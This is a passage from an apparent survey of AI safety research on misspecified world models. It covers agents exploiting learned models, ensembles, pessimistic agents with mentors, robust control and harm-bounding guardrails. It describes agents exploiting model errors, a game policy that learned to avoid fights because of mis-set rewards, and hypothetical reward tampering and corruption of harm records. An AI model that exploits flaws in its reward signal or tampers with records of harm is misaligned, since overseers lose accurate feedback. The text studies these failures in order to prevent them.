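Both of these agents have data on the action they misjudge. The agent that uses only the familiar crop treatment predicts a 60 percent success rate and observes that rate, so its record shows no error. Heidhues and colleagues similarly prove that once their overconfident agent's beliefs have settled, the random variation it infers from its results has exactly the distribution it expects, even with infinite data. But if someone made it take two different actions infinitely often, its predictions would fail for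 at least one of them. Combining deliberate variation in actions with model checking can therefore expose errors that neither would expose alone. The crop agent's forced trials did not change its preference, but checking its model against them would have shown that its estimate of 44 percent was wrong.

An agent that finds a misfit can enlarge its set of hypotheses. The crop agent only needs to let the two success rates vary independently, and a modest number of trials would then lead it to the better treatment. Finding the right extension may be harder when the missing hypothesis involves a mechanism that nobody has thought of. A model that fits better also does not always lead to better actions. In *Which misspecifications persist?*, Fudenberg and Lanzani study populations in which models that lead to better actions spread. They show that a wrong model can survive competition from one that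 fits the existing data better, because the better-fitting model may lead to an action with a lower payoff.

Some misspecification is harmless. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker who faces progressive taxes but believes tax is a fixed amount plus a constant share of income. This worker learns from experience the right expected marginal rate around their own income, and so chooses the right amount of effort. If the worker instead believed tax was proportional to income, they would mistake the average rate for the marginal rate and work too much.

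### Errors that experience misses

Experience is most useful for correcting errors that cause frequent, visible failures that the agent can recover from. If a new pesticide ruins a third of the harvests, the agent will find out within a few seasons and can go back to the old one. But it may have learned only about that pesticide. If a thousand other plans look better than the safe one because of separate errors, the agent may try them one after another and fail each time, unless it also lowers its scores for unfamiliar plans, as a calibrated agent would.

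The agent can't learn about hidden damage this way and has to measure something new to detect it. If nobody tests the groundwater, more seasons of harvest records won't reveal the poisoning, just as more pictures could not reveal the photograph in front of the camera.

Rare failures may take too long to appear. If the risk of poisoning is 1 in 1,000 per plot, an agent has a 37 percent chance of seeing none in its first 1,000 plots, and it needs about 3,000 plots to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. In the farm example, a risk of this size would make plan *b* worse than plan *a* if each poisoning did more than about 3,500 units of harm. An agent that waits for its own data may have used the wrong pesticide on thousands of plots before it sees a poisoning.

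When a failure is irreversible, the agent gets the evidence too late to use it. Records from other farms may not help either. If a single poisoning forces a farm to close and its records are lost, the records of surviving farms contain no poisonings, and an agent that learns from them will become steadily more confident that the pesticide is safe. Exploration is also dangerous, because the experiment that would correct the model is the action that causes the harm. The agent has to get its evidence another way, such as by measuring how the pesticide moves through soil samples in a laboratory.

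## How much do trained agents exploit learned world models?

An agent can avoid many serious mistakes by practising inside a learned world model, but it may learn behaviour that works only there. In experiments, the resulting loss in real performance has ranged from barely measurable to nearly total. The most consistent cause of large losses is that the model's training data leave out the actions the agent ends up preferring.

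### How researchers measure exploitation

A learned world model is usually a neural network trained to predict the next state, and sometimes the reward, from the current state and an action. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input produces a predicted sequence of events called a rollout.

An agent can use rollouts to plan. At each step it predicts the results of many action sequences, takes the first action of the best one, observes what happens and plans again. Researchers can also train a policy on rollouts, so that it doesn't need the model when it acts. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that prediction errors during planning affect the agent's next action, while errors during training spread into the policy and its value estimates.

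The simplest measure of exploitation is the predicted return minus the real one,

$$J_{T'}(\pi) - J_T(\pi),$$

where $T'$ is the learned model, $T$ is reality and $\pi$ is the policy or plan that the agent chose. Since an overoptimistic model can still rank plans correctly, some experiments also measure how much worse the chosen plan really is than the best plan the agent considered.

*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) describes an early case from 2018, in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a learned model and the agent exploited the model's errors. They responded by making the model's predictions noisier, which makes it harder for an agent to rely on any precise error. *pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) notes that other early defences were to account for the model's uncertainty when searching for plans (Kurtland Chua and colleagues, 2018) and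 to keep rollouts short (Michael Janner and colleagues, 2019).

### Planning with a learned model and with the true one

Pandya's own experiment compares plans chosen by a learned model with plans chosen by the true simulator. The agent must push a T-shaped block onto a target, and at each step it considers 256 sequences of 12 actions. Pandya trained some models only on human demonstrations, and others on a mixture of demonstrations and simulated variations with randomly changed actions. The table gives averages over 15 training runs.

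| | Demonstrations only | With varied actions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recorded actions | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Correlation between predicted and real ranking of plans | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| How far the model underestimates the chosen plan's cost | 5.93 | 2.27 |
| Extra real cost compared with the best plan | 7.56 | 2.77 |
| Share of the target covered without planning | 72.1% | 71.4% |
| Share of the target covered with planning | 43.8% | 78.4% |

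The two kinds of model predicted the results of recorded actions equally well, so a test on past data would not distinguish them. But planning with the demonstration-only model gave much worse results than not planning. Even the better model predicted that the plans it selected would move the block 10.9 pixels closer to the target, when they moved it only 1.2 pixels closer.

The agent had the exact formula for scoring results, so its values were right throughout. When Pandya kept the agent's proposed plans but used the simulator to predict their consequences, coverage rose by 12.2 percentage points. This is fairly direct evidence that wrong predictions alone can cause a substantial loss. But they don't explain all of the loss, since a version of the search that started from the previous plan covered only 49.4 percent of the target even with perfect predictions.

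Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, found little sign that their planner exploited its world model in a task called Acrobot Swingup. Across three training runs with ten test episodes each, the differences between predicted and real returns were small. They suggest that the planner avoided exploitation because it looked only 15 steps ahead and replanned after every action. Weak optimization may also have helped. The planner adjusts five candidate plans once each, using 75 model evaluations per step, while two older planners in their comparison use 120,000. Spieler and Behnke caution that models of other tasks may be less accurate.

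### A policy that learned to stop fighting

Kieto tested much longer rollouts, of 1,400 steps, in a computer game between two teams of five heroes. It trained a policy only inside a learned model of the game, then measured how often the policy beat a fixed opponent in the real game.

At first, training repeatedly collapsed. Real wins rose to about 30 in 60 games, then fell to between 0 and 8 within four to six updates. Nothing Kieto measured inside the model gave a warning. Predicted reward, predicted deaths and similar quantities correlated only weakly with real wins (between −0.37 and 0.29). Real wins correlated strongly with real kills (0.84) and real deaths (0.82), because the policy was learning to avoid fights. The model gave too much reward for safely collecting experience points, and the reward included a penalty for dying, so avoiding fights looked better than it was.

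The model predicted the right number of falling towers on its training data, but 1.79 times the actual number on games played by the final policy. Retraining it on the policy's latest games reduced this ratio to 1.16. To measure the effect of retraining, Kieto froze both versions of the model and trained the same starting policy in each. The policy won 49.0 percent of its real games after training in the old model and 58.2 percent after training in the new one.

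Kieto also kept the policy close to the version that had done best in real games and removed the penalty for dying. The full method won 70.2 percent of real games, but it needed about 46,000 real games, most of them to choose between versions of the policy. The result holds for only one opponent and one side of the map. That side wins every game when the opponent plays itself, and nobody ever won from the other side.

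The largest single improvement came from halving the reward for experience points and adding some smaller rewards, which raised the share of wins from 5.7 to 33.7 percent. As with the exaggerated penalty for poisoned groundwater, changing the utility function made up for an error in the world model. But Kieto halved this reward because the world model was known to overestimate it. An agent that was only uncertain about values would have had no reason to reduce that reward in particular.

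### Robots in generated video

Many recent world models for robots generate video of what the robot's cameras would show. They often show a robot succeeding when it would really fail. In *DreamTrue* (2026), for example, people watched generated videos of robots performing two-handed tasks and judged whether each attempt succeeded. For the baseline model, the predicted success rate $y$ was related to the real rate $x$ by roughly

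$$y = 0.919x + 0.087.$$

A policy that really succeeds 10 percent of the time would therefore appear to succeed about 18 percent of the time, while one that succeeds 90 percent of the time would appear to succeed 91 percent. The error inflates the apparent success rates of bad policies most, which is dangerous if an optimizer is choosing between policies. *DreamTrue*'s own model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

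In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) trace this bias to the training data. Human demonstrations mostly show success, so a model trained on them learns little about failure. The team let a robot play with objects for 30 hours, much of it unsupervised, and recorded many missed grasps, slips and collisions. A model trained on this play predicted success rates for 18 policies that had a correlation of 0.88 with their actual rates.

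Yin and colleagues then trained a policy with reinforcement learning inside the play model, which raised its real success rate by up to 65 percent. When they did this inside a model trained on demonstrations, the policy exploited failures that the model wrongly predicted as successes, and its real success rate fell. The play model had five times as much data as the demonstration model, but a play model trained on the same amount, six hours, also predicted every kind of failure better. The variety of the data therefore seems to matter as well as the quantity. They tested reinforcement learning inside the models on only two tasks.

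An exploitable model can still be useful. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to improve a robot policy on a simulated benchmark, allowing each method 2,500 attempts in the benchmark environment per group of tasks. The table shows success rates for policies that started with one demonstration per task.

| Method | All tasks | Longest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 40.5% | 13.8% |
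| Training directly on the attempts | 44.6% | 14.6% |
| Training in a video model treated as accurate | 50.9% | 13.8% |
| *WoVR* | 69.5% | 35.8% |

Treating the video model as accurate worked better on average than using the attempts directly, but it did not help on the longest tasks. *WoVR* starts many rollouts near points where the policy has failed, so the model has less to predict before reaching those points. It also retrains the model on attempts by the improved policy. Its video model is better too, so the comparison does not show how much each change contributed.

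These remedies all need more real experience. The *RENEW* method of Bhamidipaty and colleagues instead uses judgements of realism, and collects them for situations where three separately trained models disagree. On the puzzle game Sokoban, this reduced the model's error by about a third, while collecting judgements for randomly chosen situations slightly increased it. But the judgements came from a program that knew the right answers, and the experiments measured prediction accuracy rather than an agent's performance, so they do not yet show that people's judgements would stop an agent from exploiting a model.

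### Averaging over a hundred world models

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether an average over world models is enough. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot try actions during training, so its mistakes about actions missing from the records go uncorrected.

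The usual defence relies on an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same data, whose disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. Two well-known methods date from 2020. MOPO reduces the predicted reward wherever the models disagree, and MOReL stops a rollout when the disagreement becomes too large. A typical penalty replaces the predicted reward $\hat r(s,a)$ with

$$\hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

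where $u(s,a)$ is the disagreement about action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Ni and colleagues drop the penalty. Their method, NEUBAY, trains 100 models and weights them equally. It draws one model at random for each rollout and trains the policy to maximize its average return across all 100. The policy takes the history so far as input, so it can infer which models fit its environment and adapt.

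They illustrate the advantage with two slot machines. The records cover only one machine, which pays out half the time, and the models' predictions differ roughly ten times as much for the other. With a large enough penalty, the agent always plays the familiar machine. Without a penalty, it tries the unfamiliar machine for a while and then sticks with whichever seems better. It loses a little if the unfamiliar machine is worse but gains a lot if it is much better.

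On 33 datasets from simulated robots, the results depended on the records.

| Records | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

Averaging did relatively well when the recorded behaviour was poor and so not worth copying, or when the records covered a fair range of situations. More cautious methods did better when the records were narrow. The best cautious method had a higher average score than NEUBAY on all four benchmarks, which together contain the 33 datasets. The lead was small (83.6 to 80.1) on D4RL locomotion, a set of walking and running tasks, and large (64.9 to 28.8) on a set of mazes.

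MOPO is no longer one of the strongest cautious methods. NEUBAY averaged 80.1 across the 12 locomotion datasets, compared with 70.3 for MOPO. NEUBAY scored higher on eight datasets, MOPO scored higher on three, and they tied on one. The comparison did not include MOReL.

MOPO and NEUBAY differ in many ways besides the penalty, so Ni and colleagues also added a penalty to NEUBAY and changed nothing else. The table shows average scores, leaving out tasks where the method scored zero.

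| Tasks | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.04$ | $\lambda = 0.2$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robot hand | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Mazes | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

A small penalty made little difference on D4RL locomotion, and a large one did harm everywhere. The comparison somewhat favours averaging, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the method's other settings without a penalty. The average scores also hide large differences between datasets. On one dataset with narrow coverage, recorded from a one-legged hopping robot, the right penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. It also raised the score on a dataset of random hopping from 24.5 to 48.2, even though averaging is supposed to work best on poor data. These are two of the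 three datasets on which MOPO had beaten NEUBAY, and with the penalty NEUBAY beat MOPO on both.

Spieler and Behnke also found mixed results when they gave two existing planners a small penalty for disagreement between value estimates. One planner's score on a balancing task rose from 489 to 778, while the other's score on a reaching task fell from 5,037 to 399.

### Why long rollouts helped

NEUBAY's rollouts often last for hundreds of steps, which seems to contradict the earlier finding that a longer safe horizon requires a more accurate model. The explanation is that short rollouts have an error of their own. When a rollout stops after $H$ steps, the agent has to add its own estimate of everything that follows:

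$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \gamma^j\, \hat r_{t+j+1} + \gamma^H \hat Q.$$

The rewards $\hat r$ come from the world model, and $\hat Q$ is the agent's estimate of the remaining value. In offline learning, $\hat Q$ tends to be too high, because the agent prefers actions whose value it overestimates and gets no new real experience to correct those estimates. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error in $\hat Q$ keeps 95 percent of its size after a 5-step rollout and 13 percent after a 200-step rollout. Longer rollouts therefore help as long as they add less error than they remove by discounting $\hat Q$.

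To limit model errors, NEUBAY stops a rollout when its models disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. When it stopped at the 90th percentile of disagreement instead, the average score on D4RL locomotion fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the agent severely overestimated its returns.

NEUBAY doesn't penalize actions because the models disagree about them, but it does use disagreement to decide how far to trust the models, so the experiment doesn't test pure averaging. Ni and colleagues also chose two settings for each dataset according to how well the policy performed in the true environment. This is common practice, but an agent that had to avoid real mistakes would not have that information. Ni and colleagues accept that penalties may be appropriate where safety is critical.

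### When the models agree and are wrong

Penalties and cut-offs both depend on disagreement between models, so they can miss an error that every model shares. On the farm, both world models underestimated the danger of plan *c*. At $q = 0.2$, a penalty of one standard deviation would lower the value of plan *b* from 2.3 to −9.2 but leave plan *c* at 8.5, because the models agree completely on the value of plan *c*. An agent that searches for plans with high predicted value and low disagreement is in effect searching for errors of this kind.

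The models in an ensemble start from different random initial weights and see the data in different orders. But they usually have the same training data and architecture, so they can make the same errors where the data has gaps. For example, several video models trained on the same successful demonstrations might all predict success for a failed grasp.

Disagreement is still informative. In one of Ni and colleagues' datasets, its rank correlation with the model's prediction error was 0.80. Spieler and Behnke measured a related quantity, the disagreement between five estimates of value, on a task with a simulated running dog. This disagreement had a rank correlation with the real error of between 0.46 and 0.68, depending on how the agent chose its actions. An agent can use a signal of this strength to reject many bad plans, but large errors can remain where the estimates agree. Neither study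 measured how much of the remaining error the estimates shared.

In Ni and colleagues' experiments on D4RL locomotion, the average score rose from 65.9 with an ensemble of 5 models to 71.6 with 20 and 80.1 with 100. This suggests that the models' errors were at least partly independent. But to detect a danger missing from all the records, the agent needs new data, such as the robot's failures during play, or a model based on different assumptions.

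### Experiments with a settled goal

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the agent's goal. Pandya's planner had an exact formula for success, and Kieto specified the rewards by hand. Other agents learned to predict the reward, but for a single task with a fixed definition of success. NEUBAY's models can differ in the rewards and transitions they predict, but the differences in reward reflect uncertainty about how much an action will yield, not about which of several goals people have.

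Timor and colleagues analyse errors in learned rewards and learned dynamics together. They show that, for a standard training method, random reward errors that average to zero do not bias the direction of learning, and that the noise they add shrinks with more rollouts. This is encouraging for noisy ratings of behaviour, but it does not cover a reward function that consistently leaves out something people care about, because more rollouts would repeat the same omission.

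The experiments give good evidence that wrong predictions can ruin a plan even when the goal is right, and some evidence that a broad ensemble can reduce the damage. They give little evidence about agents that are uncertain about both the reward function and the world model. A direct test could train agents with one or many candidate reward functions and one or many world models, in all four combinations, and compare their real results under a reward function that the agents never see. The world models would also need to share some errors, because averaging cannot remove shared errors.

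## Do cautious decision rules do better than averaging?

When all of an agent's world models share an error, averaging them cannot reveal it. Several researchers instead propose changing how the agent uses its world models to make decisions, so that predictions of bad outcomes count for more.

The simplest cautious rule is to discount a plan's utility for uncertainty. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) argues that a powerful agent with an imperfect world model must estimate the uncertainty of each prediction and reduce a plan's utility if the uncertainty is high. Otherwise the agent will have an incentive to find and exploit noise in the weak parts of its model. Holtman does not give a formula, and the discount is only as good as the uncertainty estimate. If that estimate comes from disagreement between models, plan *c* gets no discount, as with the penalties used in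 offline reinforcement learning.

### The pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst case instead of averaging over its world models. The agent selects models in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a chosen level $\beta$, such as 0.95. It scores each policy by the lowest expected reward that any selected model predicts, and follows the policy with the highest score.

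When the two utility functions are still averaged and the second world model has a probability of 0.2, the plans for the farm compare as follows.

| | Average | Worst case | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan *a* | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Plan *b* | 2.3 | −20.7 | −20.7 |
| Plan *c* | 8.5 | 8.5 | −30.6 |

Planning for the worst case protects better against plan *b* than averaging does. An averaging agent prefers plan *a* to plan *b* only if the second model has a probability above 8.7 percent, while a pessimistic agent with $\beta = 0.99$ prefers it at 1 percent or more. But both agents choose plan *c*, because the two models give the same forecast for it and taking the worse one changes nothing.

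Cohen and Hutter avoid this problem by using a set of world models that contains every model a program can run within certain limits on time and memory. For any event $E$ that such a program can recognize, the set includes a model that matches the true world until $E$ happens and gives zero reward afterwards. No evidence from before $E$ can favour the true model over this one, because both make the same predictions until then. If the agent keeps this model, every plan that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will choose a plan with a positive worst-case value if there is one, and otherwise ask a mentor to act.

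If the copy has a prior probability of $w_E$, the probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

The designers don't have to know that $E$ is dangerous, or even think of it. In one of the copies, the first use of plan *c*'s pesticide ends all reward, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably avoid that pesticide.

If $w_E$ is one in a million, a 99 percent guarantee of this protection requires $\beta$ to be at least 0.99999999. The set also contains copies in which the first use of a harmless pesticide ends all reward, and the agent cannot tell which copies describe real dangers. A $\beta$ high enough to prevent a disaster therefore also blocks harmless novelties whose copies are at least as probable. The theorem assumes that the true world is in the set, and it covers only first occurrences. If someone has already poisoned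 the groundwater and rewards continued, that evidence rules out the copy in which poisoning ends them.

### What a mentor contributes

An agent this cautious would learn little by itself, so Cohen and Hutter let it hand control to a mentor, which may be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor acts.

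Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability that the agent will ask the mentor falls to zero. On the farm, the mentor could try new pesticides that the agent would never have tried, giving the agent the evidence it needs to stop overrating their risks.

The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 0.5. The mentor tosses a fair coin and earns 0.75 on average, but the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. The theorems give no estimate of how long any of this takes, and the mentor may cause a disaster while the agent is learning. Cohen and Hutter offer only informal arguments that the agent would do much better than a human mentor in a complex world.

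Pessimism may also discourage tampering with rewards. Holding the card marked 10 up to the farm's camera has a worst case of 2, while ordinary work earns the usual 7. The agent therefore leaves the card alone as long as it keeps both hypotheses about its goal. Cohen and Hutter describe their version of this argument as informal, and say that reassuring arguments should meet a higher standard than worrying ones.

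### Guarding against nearby models

Robust control is a way of choosing actions that will still work reasonably well if the agent's model is somewhat wrong. The agent considers every model within a certain distance of its own, instead of a list of alternatives. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent applies this idea to its transition model by planning for the worst transition probabilities within some margin of error.

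Suppose the real risk of poisoned groundwater under plan *c* could be up to $d$ higher than the 0.5 percent in the farm's models. The worst-case value of plan *c* is then $8.505 - 99d$, which falls below plan *a*'s 5.5 once $d$ exceeds 3.0 percentage points. The real risk is 39.5 points higher than predicted, but the margin $d$ only has to include a model with a risk high enough to change the decision.

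However, plan *a* must also have no such margin, or a much smaller one. If the familiar pesticide might also poison the groundwater with probability $d$, plan *a* is worth $5.5 - 95.5d$ in the worst case, and plan *c* stays ahead until $d$ reaches 86 percentage points. Distrusting all of the model's predictions equally makes every plan look worse but hardly changes the ranking, so the designers have to know which predictions deserve more distrust.

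Cohen and Hutter make a related objection to research on robust Markov decision processes, which assumes that the agent approximately knows every transition probability. To have that knowledge, the agent would need to have observed the failures it is supposed to avoid.

With a wide margin, the agent also rejects new pesticides that really do have a risk of 0.5 percent, and loses 3.0 each time. If every new pesticide with this forecast is either that safe or as dangerous as plan *c*, rejecting them all is better than accepting them all only if more than 7.7 percent are dangerous.

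### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

Economists separate three kinds of uncertainty that these rules address. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) describes risk as uncertainty about outcomes when the probabilities are known, ambiguity as uncertainty about which model is right, and misspecification as the possibility that no model under consideration is right. A known 1 percent chance of poisoning is risk. Not knowing which of the farm's two world models is right about plan *b* is ambiguity, and plan *c* is a case of misspecification.

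A plain worst case over the agent's models guards against ambiguity but treats misspecification as if it did not exist. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues therefore let the agent consider every probability distribution $p$, with a penalty for distance from its set of models $Q$. In the most tractable version, which Hansen and Sargent had proposed earlier, the value of a plan is

$$\min_{p}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_p[u] + \lambda \min_{q \in Q} \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\Big\}.$$

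Here $u$ is utility, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far $p$ is from the closest model in $Q$. The smaller $\lambda$ is, the more the agent guards against its models being wrong. The table shows the effect on plan *c*.

| $\lambda$ | Risk of poisoning in the worst distribution | Value of plan *c* |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.5% | 8.5 |
| 100 | 1.3% | 8.2 |
| 50 | 3.5% | 7.5 |
| 30 | 12% | 5.3 |
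| 20 | 42% | −1.6 |

The agent switches to plan *a* when $\lambda$ falls below about 31. Plan *a* keeps its value of 5.5 at every $\lambda$ because the divergence is infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to an outcome the model assigns zero probability. This solves the problem of uniform distrust, but it also means that if both world models had put plan *c*'s risk at exactly zero, the agent would not have rejected plan *c* at any value of $\lambda$.

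Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues derive their general rule from axioms about rational preference. In their account, one option is clearly better than another if it does better on every model after allowing for misspecification, and the agent decides cautiously when the better option depends on the model. The axioms do not determine how large $\lambda$ should be. The formula also treats a guess the same as a well-tested estimate. At $\lambda = 30$, the agent would reject a pesticide even if thousands of trials had confirmed that its risk was 0.5 percent.

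It matters what the agent is allowed to distort. Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, distort the agent's probabilities for its models, while leaving each model's own predictions alone. If model $M$ has probability $P(M)$ and gives a plan the value $V_M$, the plan's overall value is

$$\frac{1}{k}\ln \sum_M P(M)\, e^{k V_M}.$$

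As $k$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average, and as $k$ approaches minus infinity, it becomes the worst case. The value of plan *b* falls from 2.3 under the average to −6.6 at $k = -0.1$, and approaches −20.7 in the worst case. Plan *c* is worth 8.5 for every $k$, because both models give it the same value and shifting probability between them changes nothing. To detect the problem with plan *c*, a rule has to include predictions that none of the agent's models makes.

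### Hypotheses that are sets

An agent can also build this wider range of predictions into its hypotheses. An ordinary world model gives an exact probability for everything, so any such model of a complicated world is almost certainly false. A hypothesis can instead be a set of distributions that share some property, and it is true if the real distribution is anywhere in the set. Infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, is a theory of learning and decision-making based on hypotheses of this kind.

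For example, the agent could hypothesize that the familiar pesticide is safe and that an untested one poisons the groundwater with a probability between 0 and 50 percent. This hypothesis is true of the real farm, although the agent has no model of the soil chemistry. In the worst case, plan *c* is worth 9 − 99 × 0.5 = −40.5, so the agent chooses plan *a*.

If the hypothesis is true, the agent's expected utility will be at least the best worst-case value, which is 5.5 here. This improves on the usual realizability assumption because an agent might know some true constraints on the world even if, as Demski and Garrabrant argued, an agent inside the world cannot store a complete model of it.

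However, the agent is guaranteed no more than 5.5. If the new pesticide is as safe as the farm's models predict, the agent gives up 3.0 and the guarantee still holds. The designers also have to choose the right set of distributions. If the set allowed risks only up to 3 percent, plan *c* would have a worst-case value of 6.0 and the agent would choose it. If the set allowed every possible distribution, the guarantee would certainly hold, but every plan would have a worst case of −90 and the agent would have no basis for choosing between them.

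### Bounding the probability of harm

A narrower approach applies pessimism only to harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that blocks an action if, under a plausible theory of the world, the action is too likely to cause harm. The agent can pursue its goals in any way the guardrail permits.

They compare the theories to a committee on which one unknown member is right. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority, but the most alarmed member's estimate of harm is always at least as high as the right member's. Some theories are much less credible than others, so the guardrail keeps a theory only if its posterior probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior probability,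 the probability that the true theory always stays in the set is at least $1-\delta$. As long as it is in the set, the set's highest estimate of the probability of harm is an upper bound on the real probability.

Suppose the farm's designers permit at most a 5 percent chance of poisoning and give the second world model a probability of 0.1. The average forecast for plan *b* is 3.9 percent, so a guardrail based on averaging would allow it. If $\alpha$ is at most 0.1, the cautious guardrail uses the second model's forecast of 30 percent and blocks the plan. Both guardrails allow plan *c*.

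Bengio and colleagues compared cautious and averaging guardrails in a simulated game with ten actions, in which an unusually high reward made the machine explode. The agent considered 1,024 reward rules and initially gave each the same probability. With averaging, there were no deaths when the permitted risk was small, but deaths were frequent when it was larger. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few deaths but little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rejected few actions and deaths were frequent. At intermediate values, its results were similar to those of averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

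This is the most direct comparison of the two approaches, and it shows no clear advantage for caution. Guaranteeing a 95 percent probability that the true rule stayed in the set would have required an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, well within the range where the agent does almost nothing. The candidates also always included the true rule, so the experiment did not test how well either guardrail works when the true rule is missing.

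Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk, either. An agent that took a 10 percent risk of dying at each of the game's 25 steps would have a 93 percent chance of dying before the end, even if the guardrail's probability estimates were exact.

The approach can also guard against tampering with records of harm. One theory may predict whether harm occurs and another whether the records show it, and the evidence cannot distinguish them while the records are accurate. A guardrail with a small enough $\alpha$ probably keeps both theories. If tampering counts as a harm under the theory about actual harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. Once someone has corrupted the records, though, new evidence will favour the theory about the records.

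### From the most alarmed theory to an honest predictor

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) made this work part of a wider proposal called Scientist AI, a system that predicts what will happen without having goals of its own. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues gave a formal argument for the safety of such a predictor. They train it to approximate a Bayesian posterior and never reward it for the effects its predictions have on the world. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much.

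This guardrail uses the predictor's own estimate of harm rather than the highest estimate from any plausible theory, so the 2026 proposal returns to averaging. Its main theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that systematically understates harm. Suppose that, before training, at most a fraction $R$ of the predictors at any given level of accuracy are dangerous, and that training multiplies this fraction by at most $C$. The probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most $CR$. For example, if $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The theorem does not give values for $R$ or $C$, but Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ should be tiny because a large harm would take many coordinated errors, and that $C$ should be small because training never rewards such coordination.

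Bengio and colleagues define a dangerous predictor by the expected harm under the ideal posterior rather than the harm that would actually occur, so their argument does not cover mistakes caused by a lack of data. If the ideal posterior put plan *c*'s risk at 0.5 percent and the designers accepted an increase of that size, a predictor that gave the same figure would count as safe. The theorem would therefore offer no protection against plan *c*, and Bengio and colleagues say explicitly that it does not settle whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

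### Armstrong's case against the minimum

Armstrong argues in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* that if designers have a good reason to expect a cautious rule to work, they can use that reason to improve the average instead. For new pesticides, the break-even figure is 7.7 percent. If designers think that more than 7.7 percent of plans like *c* are as dangerous as *c*, they can give that danger its proper probability, and the averaging agent will reject the plan. If they think the figure is lower, rejecting the plan does more harm than good on average. A purely cautious rule involves the same trade-off but leaves it implicit.

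Armstrong also shows that maximizing only the minimum can lose an unlimited amount of value. In his example, people may or may not need to keep certain variables above zero. If one variable is already below zero, an agent that maximizes the minimum will let all the others fall almost to zero for a tiny chance of raising that one.

The same can happen with world models. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of one in a trillion to a model that predicts a 99.9 percent chance of poisoned groundwater if the agent continues with plan *a*, and a 99.8 percent chance if it closes the farm. If a closed farm with clean water is worth 0, closing the farm is better by about 0.08 in that model and worse by 5.5 in the others. An agent that judges each option by its lowest expected value across all its models will close the farm.

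Cohen and Hutter's $\beta$ and Bengio and colleagues' $\alpha$ are meant to exclude such models. But Cohen and Hutter's theorem relies on copies of the world that may be very improbable, so a threshold low enough to keep those copies will also keep many absurd models. The designers need some way to distinguish far-fetched warnings from useful ones, and the obvious way is to use probabilities.

Armstrong admits that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since he built the average with care but took a crude minimum over the same utility functions. A carefully designed minimum would look much like a carefully designed average. He also allows that people may be too clever when they try to write down everything they know, in which case a crude minimum could be safer in practice. This is a serious objection to his argument, because designers may be right to distrust their models even if they can't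 put a probability on each way those models could fail.

### When the world chooses the worst case

Minimum rules make most sense when an opponent is trying to cause the worst case. A commenter on Armstrong's post uses the landmine example to argue that the driver should look for the worst distribution of mines, because the enemy will have done the same when laying them.

With two equally long roads, tossing a coin was better than a predictable choice. This is still true if the driver loses 10 by hitting the mine and an extra 2 by taking the right-hand road, which is longer. A driver who thinks the mine is equally likely to be on either road always goes left, and loses 10 every time if the enemy expects this and mines that road. A driver who minimizes the worst-case loss tosses a coin and loses 6 on average, wherever the mine is.

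Averaging with better beliefs does not fully replace the coin. The enemy's best strategy is to mine the left-hand road 60 percent of the time. A driver who knows this expects to lose 6 on either road, so averaging gives no reason to randomize. But a driver who settles on one road becomes predictable again. For averaging to favor randomizing, the driver would need a world model in which the enemy responds to the driver's strategy.

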